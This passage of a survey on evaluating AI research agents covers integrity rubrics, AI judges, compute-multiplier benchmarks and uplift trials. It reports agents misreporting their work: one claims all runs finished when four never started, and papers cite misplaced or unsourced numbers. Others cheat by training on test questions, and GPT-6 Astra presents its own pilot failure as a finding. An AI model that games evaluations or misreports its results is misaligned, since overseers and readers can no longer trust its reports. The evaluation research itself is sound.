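Each condition consists of many yes-or-no items. Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded every submission four times, and an item counts as passed if it passes in at least three of the four gradings. Under strict scoring, a submission must pass every item in all three conditions. Lee and colleagues also report a lenient score that requires passing 90% of the items.

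None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one submission was complete, and none was sufficient. The agents differed much more in their scores for individual items.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Papers passing every integrity item | Papers passing 90% of integrity items | Papers passing 90% of sufficiency items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
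| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Five other agents | 54–65% | 44–67% | 0 of 75 | 0 of 75 | 0 of 75 |

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs. In 58, the agent accepted its own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. Its completion check used the list in that script, so it reported that all 41 runs had finished, although four planned runs had never started. In 34 runs the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of trying again, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations did.

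### What strict scoring does to the result

A submission in this benchmark must pass about 18 integrity items on average. An agent with an independent 98% chance of passing each one would pass all 18 about 70% of the time (0.98¹⁸), which is close to Astra's result. At 90% per item, it would pass all of them only 15% of the time. Across all three conditions, a submission must pass about 79 items, so even an agent with a 98% chance on each would produce a fully valid paper only about one time in five. These figures are rough because real failures tend to cluster in the same papers, but they show how an agent can do a lot of competent work and still produce no fully valid papers.

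Many of the failures also concern record-keeping. The judge found missing or inadequate files in 128 of the 135 submissions and recorded a missed scientific target in 83. Some of the other 52 results might well interest a scientist, even if the agent did not save its plan.

Strictness is easier to defend for integrity, because one false claim can undermine a whole paper. Lee and colleagues call the 114 papers that failed "not honest". Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reanalysed the released judgments and files and found that most failures were less sinister. Typically, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine. The judge almost never found signs of deliberate cheating, such as results typed directly into the code.

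Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers, labelling 256 from 18 submissions. Of these, 211 were genuine claims about results, and the agents' records did not support 53 of them. In 47 of those cases, the number was in the agent's files but referred to something else. One paper reported an error of 0.045 that was the standard deviation from a different experiment. Another gave 1.57 as the cost of a quantum method, when the matching number in the files was a time in seconds. The other six numbers had no source in the files, though some came from earlier literature or from calculations that the agent never saved.

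These mistakes still make a paper unreliable, and a reader can't tell an honest mix-up from a lie by looking at the number. Searching the agent's files for each reported number doesn't help much. A misplaced number is in the files by definition, and the files hold so many numbers that even an invented one will usually match something. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched for values they had deliberately altered, they found a match for about 88% of them. Their own checker therefore also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file. Human readers agreed with 78 of its 85 approvals. It approved only about a third of the claims that the records supported, so the lack of approval is not evidence of an error.

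Other testers look for dishonesty directly. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), for instance, tests whether agents fabricate or misrepresent results when under pressure to finish a task. Such a test could help distinguish carelessness from deceit, which is rarely possible from a finished paper.

### Checking the AI judge

All of these pass rates depend on one AI judge. Lee and colleagues checked the judge by sending the original scientists three anonymous AI-written papers each. The scientists said whether each paper had achieved its goal, listed its main weaknesses, and compared its quality with that of their own work. Lee and colleagues divided the answers into separate criticisms and looked for a rubric item covering each one.

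| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The judge is therefore good at detecting the failures the scientists had specified, but less good at assessing whether the science is worthwhile. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had led to the new method. The judge, given the same summaries, rated the paper's use of the literature as substantive.

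Because the check starts from the scientists' criticisms, it can show that the judge misses few real faults, but not how often the judge finds faults that aren't there. A judge that failed every item of every paper would agree with every criticism. To measure false alarms, Lee and colleagues would need papers that the scientists consider good, and so far they have none.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same rubric in a different harness, which gives some idea of how much the result depends on the grader. Opus passed 12 of them on integrity, whereas Astra had passed 6. The two judges disagreed on eight papers, and Opus was more lenient on seven of them. Nobody has established which judge was right, so the count of 114 failures could be considerably too high.

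Lee and colleagues chose Astra as the judge partly for its consistency. When Astra and Opus each graded 52 submissions four times, Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of them, compared with 57.7% for Opus. These figures don't show whether the grades were correct, since a model can make the same mistake each time.

Astra was also the highest-scoring agent, so it may have favoured its own papers. Two findings count against this. The Claude judge also ranked the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, and the number checker, which contains no AI model, traced 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers and 63% in Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Astra and Sol's top ranking on integrity is therefore more trustworthy than the number of papers that passed.

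Claude Opus 5.5's low figure of 14% is odd because the judge rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge examines only a few headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 reports correctly. If so, the judge may be too lenient in some respects and too strict in others.

### Would human papers pass?

Nobody knows how many human papers would pass the same rubric. In ResearchArena, the 200 human papers went only to the reviewer that reads manuscripts, so the 31% of Claude Code papers that didn't match their records can't be compared with a human rate. In *Into the Unknown*, nobody had yet pursued the 15 directions, so there was no human work to compare.

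Some human papers would certainly fail. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite work that used statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from other statistics in the same paper, to check roughly 250,000 p-values in psychology. About half of the papers had at least one inconsistency. Statcheck uses only the text, so comparing those papers with the original records could reveal more errors, including the kind of misplaced numbers that agents produce. Most published papers would probably also fail on completeness, because no journal required researchers to keep a dated plan and a log of every run.

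The original 15 papers offer an easy first test. Their authors could collect whatever records they still have, and the same judge could apply the general integrity items, such as whether the numbers match the logs. If 5 of the 15 passed, Astra's 11 out of 15 would look like careful work by human standards, though a human author who had known about the rubric in advance would surely have kept better records.

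A fairer comparison would give experienced researchers the same directions, instructions and computing power, and pay them to finish. This would be expensive, since each direction could take months, but even a few attempts would make the scores easier to interpret. The researchers might find that some of the scientists' targets are impossible, because a promising direction can fail however skilled the researcher is. An agent that accurately reported such a failure would lose marks. If the researchers met the targets, the agents' failures would be much stronger evidence of a lack of research ability.

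Human attempts would also supply good papers, which the check on the judge lacks. If the scientists praised a paper that the judge failed, Lee and colleagues could find the rubric item responsible and decide whether it was a reasonable requirement. The scientists could also grade the human and AI papers together without knowing which were which. Neither the shadow evaluations nor the rubric has allowed this so far.

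## Measuring experimental judgement by the computing time it saves

Testers can more easily have people attempt the same work as an agent when the task is short and a program can score the result. Instead of asking for a paper, they can give the agent a starting solution, a limited amount of computing and a quantity to improve. In the bird project, the agent would start with the model that mislabels 40% of birds in the rain. It could use any method to lower the error rate, which would be scored on rainy recordings that the agent never sees.

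### From RE-Bench to FrontierML

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produced an early test of this kind, *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024). It has seven machine learning engineering tasks, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. The experts scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. An agent that falls short of such a solution may therefore have done no worse than most experts.

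In *PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026), the agent must turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant. It has ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor, to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the official assistants made by leading developers. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer results for one base model, Qwen3-4B, which scores 4.5% before further training. GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 36.5%, closing about four fifths of the gap to the official assistant's 44.8%.

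That average combines very different results. Sol's version scored 93.5% on a benchmark of calling software tools correctly, where the official one scored 84.0%. On ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests, Sol's version scored 13.6% and the official one 49.2%. The two were also developed under different conditions. The agent could specialise its model for one benchmark at a time, while the official assistant has to handle all of them, but the official developers were not limited to ten hours on one processor.

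Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or downloading an already trained assistant. Preparation for this kind of task may also explain part of the rise in scores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several harnesses that have raised PostTrainBench scores, and introduces practice tasks for training agents in the skill the benchmark tests.

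*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of work, including building datasets and designing the rewards that steer a model's training. Its 20 tasks come from 14 papers, and each has a reference solution and limits on time and computing, according to *Interaction as Intelligence Part II* (2025). The agents, which ran on 2025 models such as GPT-5, were better at coding than at long-term decisions. Wu and colleagues describe them as impatient and poor at managing resources. The agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results.

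An agent in such tests usually gets a score to guide it, but FrontierML, a benchmark from the startup Synthetic Sciences, withholds the scoring criteria (Radar Digital, *FrontierML*, 2026). The agent has 12 hours for each of 25 machine learning problems, and has to devise its own measure of progress and decide how far to trust it. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average of the five models, 0.523 on a normalised scale. None of them reached the high-performance level on any problem, but that is hard to interpret without knowing how often experts would reach it in 12 hours.

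Two benchmarks released within days of each other in December 2026 had very different pass rates. FrontierCS 2 gives an agent five hours to replace code deleted from a published computer science project with code that performs better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of 48 tasks, according to *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026). Meta's Mini-Frontier-Lab has 29 tasks drawn from the work of a language-model laboratory. *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agent, Fable 5.2, reached the expert standard in 3.4% of attempts. The rates don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks differ, but neither shows how close the failures came to passing or how much a success was worth.

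### Separating judgement from coding

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn measure experimental judgement by the computing time that good experiments save, a unit that means the same thing on every task. They also try to measure judgement separately from coding. TasteVal scores what a model's chosen experiments achieve, whereas TASTE compares a model's preferences with those of researchers.

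The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words but never writes or runs experimental code. A second agent, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the numbers. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in score should come from the Researcher. The Coder may not fill important gaps in a description or suggest what to try next, and two AI monitors enforce these rules. The split doesn't seem to hold models back, since Opus 4.8 did about as well when it played both roles.

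Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret but have published another that they did not use. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, and the Coder trains a small language model on them. The score is the model's average error in predicting new text, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text. It also has to decide how much bad text to discard. A sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share and filter nothing, as a baseline for later choices.

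Each run has 40 hours of computing on one H100 and must finish within 120 hours. Only time when the H100 is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the Researcher can think between experiments without using up the allowance.

The 24 human experts had the same limits and Coder. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the *expert baseline*, which is a demanding standard because a model's result is an average over six runs per task.

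### The compute multiplier

If the best expert uses all 40 GPU-hours to reach a certain score, and a model first reaches it after 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 40/20 = 2. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker run:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours at that score / model's GPU-hours at that score.

The multiplier is below 1 when the model is weaker than the expert. For example, if the expert passes the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

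The overall multiplier is the geometric mean of the multipliers on each task, which for two tasks is the square root of their product. A model with multipliers of 4 and 0.25 has an overall multiplier of √(4 × 0.25) = 1, so it is as efficient as the expert overall. The ordinary average would be 2.125, making the model seem about twice as efficient as the expert. But the expert's multipliers relative to the model are 0.25 and 4, which have the same average, so the expert would also seem about twice as efficient as the model.

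The weaker run counts as having used all 40 hours even if it stopped improving much earlier. If an expert reaches a score of 1.0 after 15 hours and gets no further, while a model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and ends at 1.05, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2, even though the expert reached 1.0 first. Stalled runs are common. Only 43% of Fable 5.1's runs and 21% of GPT-5's improved after the first 30 hours. The rule can hurt either side, since a stalled model is also counted as using all 40 hours, but it means that the multiplier doesn't always measure time actually saved. AutoResearchExam, a 29-task benchmark from Bespoke Labs, instead scores how quickly an agent improves a hidden test result over 24 hours.

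### Why final results improve more slowly

The *performance multiplier* ignores time and compares only the final results. A deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1:

performance multiplier = (model's score − weak score) / (expert's score − weak score).

In the language task, if the weak solution had an error of 5.0, the expert 4.0 and the model 3.9, the multiplier would be (3.9 − 5.0)/(4.0 − 5.0) = 1.1.

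The two multipliers can differ because improvements usually get harder to find. Suppose an expert reaches 0.8 on this scale after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, so each doubling of computing time adds 0.1. A model that makes the same progress in half the time reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. Its compute multiplier is 2, but its performance multiplier is only 1.1. A model four times as efficient as the expert would reach 1.2 after 40 hours, which is only 9% better than the first model's result even though its compute multiplier is twice as high.

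The measured results show the same pattern.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
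| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 was more efficient than the expert baseline, but the size of its lead is very uncertain because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ between them by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the tasks, though excluding that task for everyone hardly changes its result.

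The figure of 2.30 is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and then convert the result into a comparison with the experts. They do this because comparing a model directly with experts it has overtaken shows only how soon it passed their best score, not how far it improved afterwards. For example, if a model is twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.2 times as efficient as the experts, the model's multiplier is 2.4. The conversion rates between reference points vary up to ninefold across tasks, which adds to the uncertainty.

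Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trends than in any single model's figure. Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier shows no clear acceleration, and has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. At these recent rates, the compute multiplier grows by a factor of 16 in a year and the performance multiplier by a factor of 1.8. Both trends can be right if each doubling of efficiency adds a fixed amount to the final result, because exponential growth in efficiency then produces only steady improvement in results.

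A model can have a high multiplier without being better at every part of the work. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the results of identical runs differed, and later disregarded any single improvement smaller than that difference. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had less protection against counting a chance improvement as a real one.

### What a saved hour is worth

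Computing time has a price, so the computing time that good judgement saves is easier to value in money than a score of 60% on a test. A laboratory that doubles its researchers' compute multiplier gets the same results as if its processors ran twice as fast. Having twice as many processors is different, because researchers can run more experiments at once but still have to wait for one round of results before planning the next.

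At TasteVal's scale, the computing saved is worth little. Jaffe and Sherburn price an H100 at $2.50 an hour, so 20 saved hours are worth $50. An average run with Opus 5.5 costs $282, and at most $100 of that is for the processor, so the AI models cost more than the computing they can save. The larger saving is in salaries, since the experts' runs cost $9,123 on average.

The savings would be much greater in large experiments. Running 10,000 processors for 100 hours costs $2.5 million at the same price, so a researcher who needed half the time would save $1.25 million. This estimate assumes that a model's judgement on one processor carries over to thousands, which TasteVal doesn't test. The multiplier also doesn't measure the productivity of a whole company, which depends on other work as well as experiments.

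More thinking may also replace some computing. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 generate at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment, it became about 1.38 times as efficient and the total cost rose by 53%. The model often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with conditions for stopping an experiment early. The interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. If the gain is real, the extra thinking was poor value with computing at $2.50 an hour but would be a bargain on a large cluster.

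### Problems without a quick score

The Researcher in TasteVal never chooses the problem. It also gets a reliable score, typically within ten minutes of finishing an experiment, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to work out what a good result would look like.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured the value of having a score by withholding it on four of the tasks. Without the score, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. Both models built their own tests in almost every run, but Opus 4.5 mostly made them from its training data, and the tests often predicted the real score poorly. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts had the score, so these figures understate how well the models would compare with people who also lacked it.

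Feedback in a biology laboratory can take weeks. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from LABBench2, tests judgement in this setting using the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics. In each of 20 tasks, the agent sees what the laboratory knew at some point and must choose a next step. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. Agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria come from what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for an equally good alternative. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the judgement measured by TasteVal extends to fields where each experiment is slow and expensive.

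Improving a number may not require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component absent from the literature. But the experts' submissions had none either. Of these, 72% combined known techniques, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% altered a known component. The tasks therefore can't show whether models are less inventive than people. Similarly, in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents trying to improve results on 25 scientific tasks mostly used the same standard engineering methods and rarely made changes specific to the scientific problem.

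Progress on tasks with a clear score therefore supports only a limited conclusion about research. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance in a contest to train a small language model efficiently. But it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

### From eight tasks to a forecast

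Forecasters have had to guess how fast AI's research taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a rate and put it into two existing models of AI progress. They describe the results as naive extrapolations.

The first is the AI Futures Model, some of whose creators helped design TasteVal. It includes a possible "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of progress come faster than the last. One of its creators, Daniel Kokotajlo, had assumed that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. In TasteVal's recent trend, taste doubles every 4.6 points. Using that figure raises the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

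The second is an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep speeding up its own development without more computing power. With TasteVal's rate, this happens across most of the range they consider plausible for the return to better researchers, but only if AI directs all the research. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, it happens only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the spending.

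Both calculations assume that the recent trend continues and that judgement improves as fast in large experiments as in those run on one processor. The forecast for superintelligence also assumes that other skills, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate. This is the weakest assumption because TasteVal doesn't measure those skills.

The trend also can't continue for long on tasks of this size. Two more years of doubling every three months would multiply Opus 5.5's figure by 256, to about 590. A model would then need only four minutes of computing to match an expert's 40 hours, which is less time than scoring a single submission can take. Testers would need larger tasks, and new experts to attempt them, to find out whether the trend was continuing.

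Adding tasks without a visible score would be particularly useful. Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5 lost similar shares of their efficiency when the score was withheld, so there is no sign yet that progress is slower on such tasks. But two models and four tasks are too few to establish a trend.

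## Research assistance and its economic value

The compute multiplier can measure the value of well-chosen experiments, but researchers also use AI for jobs such as fixing code, summarising papers and drafting plans. This help mostly saves them time. Testers have measured the help in four ways: the quality of the work people delegate, the share of tasks AI completes, the time people save, and the extra research they produce. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Suppose the bird researcher delegates ten pieces of work to an agent.

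| Measure | A good result | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of delegated work | The ten pieces meet 80% of the researcher's requirements on average | Every piece has a fault that makes it unusable |
| Share of tasks completed | Six of the ten are usable as they stand | Finding out which six takes longer than doing all ten by hand |
| Time saved | The researcher finishes the analysis two weeks early | The next experiment has to wait for the rainy season anyway |
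| Extra research output | The researcher publishes two papers instead of one | Nobody needed the second paper |

### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents can complete. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video production and game development. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and a project counts as automated if human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best agent at the time automated 2.5% of the projects, or about 6. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would be about 99.

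Hardly any of these projects are research, and in nearly all of them a client has already decided what to make. The rise is good evidence that agents have become better at long, messy jobs, which research also involves, but not that they can tell which jobs are worth doing. The index also doesn't measure time saved, since a client would still have to work out which 41% of the deliveries to accept.

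Epoch AI's Automation Reports come closer to research because their tasks are drawn from the organisation's own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October 2026 the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average.

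That 65% measures quality, and Hong and colleagues still count such a task as failed because they would have rejected or revised the same work from a colleague. The missing items may also be the hard ones. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, so anyone who trusted the write-up would have been worse off than with no pilot.

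Only part of the test is research, so the average is a poor estimate of research ability. It may also understate progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that AI masters, the average can stay below 100% indefinitely even as people hand over more work to AI. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer and older models met the employee standard.

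### Listing what researchers do

To know how much of a researcher's job a test covers, testers need a list of the tasks in that job. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its descriptions are too broad to help with AI research. The closest occupation has 15 tasks. The first, analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

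Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The running category includes watching training runs for signs of trouble and keeping large computer clusters working. Each task gets a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves the result.

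Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and the results depend just as much on how research is divided into tasks. Suppose AI can lead on all coding but can't choose experiments. It then leads on 90% of a list that splits coding into nine tasks and counts choosing experiments as one, but on only 50% if coding is also a single task. Epoch AI splits a task when its parts would plausibly become automated at very different times. This rule is sensible but requires a forecast. Weighting tasks by working hours avoids the splitting problem but gives more weight to execution.

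A list of today's tasks will also go out of date. For example, AI agents may not need to write memos to each other, so a laboratory could automate its research without automating memo-writing.

### Figures from inside the laboratories

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, so direct evidence has to come from within AI companies. The companies then choose the measure, collect the data and publish the result.

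Working without human intervention, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The hours are estimates of how long a person would have needed.

In the method that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described in September, an AI classifier examined each session and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which can leave a wide range of possible success rates. For example, if the classifier could judge 60 of 100 tasks and found that 46% of those had succeeded, the true number of successes among the 100 could be anywhere from 28 to 68. OpenAI also uses "researcher" to mean anyone in the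 research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the rise in the success rate may come from people learning what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If staff delegated equal numbers of these two tasks, the overall rate would be 52%. If they switched to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents. To separate the effect of better delegation from that of better agents, OpenAI could give its March and October models the same sample of tasks.

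The 46% also excludes tasks that nobody delegated, which probably include many of the most important ones. High-level planning made up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced in August, though a good decision can take only a few words to write down.

Anthropic's figure covers more of the work but measures it less directly. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents. It sorted the tasks into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale.

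No part of the work reached level 5, but over 90% was at level 3 or higher. The index weights tasks by human working time, so 26% is a share of working hours, not of tasks. Staff didn't necessarily save 26% of their time, because someone who closely supervises Claude on a task that it leads may save little.

A Claude model rating Claude's work could share its blind spots and, for instance, accept an agent's own account of how little help it needed. Anthropic could check this by choosing a few hundred tasks at random and having the people who worked on them rate them too. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor such figures. The evaluators would also need to see how success and leadership relate to results. Neither the 46% nor the 26% includes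 the hours people spent briefing agents and checking their work.

### What checking costs

Those hours decide whether delegation saves time. Let *h* be the hours a person would need for a task, *q* the agent's chance of completing it, and *c* the hours a person spends briefing the agent and checking the result. Assume that the check catches every failure and that the person then does the failed task from scratch. On average, delegation takes

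*c* + (1 − *q*)*h*

hours of human time. That is less than *h* only if *c* is less than *qh*. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, briefing and checking must therefore take less than 0.46 × 3 = 1.38 hours. If they take half an hour, the average task costs 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours, a saving of 29%. If they take two hours, it costs 3.62 hours, and the researcher would have done better to work alone.

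| Task | Success rate | Hours of briefing and checking at which delegation stops saving time |
|---|---|---|
| Any three-hour task | 46% | 1.38 |
| Any six-hour task | 35% | 2.10 |
| Three hours of monitoring training runs | 79% | 2.37 |
| Three hours of writing serving code | 25% | 0.75 |

The last two rows assume that the success rates for those kinds of work apply to three-hour tasks. The six-hour task allows more checking than the average three-hour one because each success saves more, even though agents fail at it more often. But longer work also takes longer to check.

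Some of the assumptions are too pessimistic. A failed attempt may contain code worth keeping, and a short hint may correct an agent that has gone wrong. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The 46% figure excludes these assisted successes, although they may still save time.

The assumption that checking catches every failure is too optimistic, especially when agents' write-ups contain false claims that a reader can't spot without opening the logs. Suppose the check misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes ten hours to untangle. Redoing the failures that the check catches takes an average of 0.54 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.46 hours per task, and the missed ones add 0.54 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.54 hours. To save time overall, briefing and checking must then take less than about one hour, instead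 of 1.38. Ten hours is a low estimate if the missed error ends up in a published paper.

Using AI for research takes money as well as human time. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays less than that for its own models, but a university would have to pay list price.

### Randomised trials of uplift

Researchers' own reports of how much time AI saves them may be wrong. The best-known evidence comes from a software trial that Becker and colleagues at METR ran in early 2025. It involved 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks in open-source projects that the developers knew well. For each task, the team randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

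Randomisation made that discovery possible. People tend to give AI the tasks it handles well, so comparing the tasks they did with and without it would exaggerate its benefit. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks alike on average, so any large difference in time is probably due to the AI.

The slowdown result is out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both 95% intervals included no effect (from 38% less time to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). The true speedup was probably larger, because by then many developers were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI likely helps most with those tasks. In July, METR (2026) said that an accurate trial of researchers'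 productivity is very difficult to run.

Trials are even harder to run on research because projects are long and vary so much. If the standard deviation of their duration is half the average, a trial needs about 16 × 0.5² / 0.2² = 100 projects with AI and another 100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% saving in time. If each project takes two months, like the bird project, the trial would take 33 years of researchers' time. Testers can use shorter tasks, but then they measure how much AI helps with those tasks rather than with whole projects.

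The few randomised trials with scientists have taken this shorter route. Brodeur and colleagues (2025) assigned 288 researchers in 103 teams to check published social science papers without AI, with AI assistance, or by letting AI lead. Teams with AI assistance reproduced results about as often as teams without it, but found 0.7 fewer major errors per team. Teams that let AI lead did much worse on both. The teams used ChatGPT in 2024, and the CORE-Bench results show that current agents are far better at reproducing papers. The missed errors are a more lasting concern, because people who rely on an assistant may read less carefully however good it is.

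At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues had an AI system suggest improvements to over 20,000 randomly selected peer reviews. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. Blinded judges found the revised reviews more informative, and they were 80 words longer on average. The suggestions therefore improved quality without saving anyone time, and reviewers in the AI group had longer discussions with the papers' authors afterwards. These findings do not show whether the suggestions led conferences to choose better papers.

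Because trials are slow, laboratories also rely on staff surveys. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. If AI lets a researcher do five days' work in one day, but three of those five days go on charts the researcher would never have made by hand, speed has risen fivefold and value only about twofold. The distinction helps, but it can't correct for people misjudging their own speed. In the same month, METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

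### The materials laboratory that nobody could confirm

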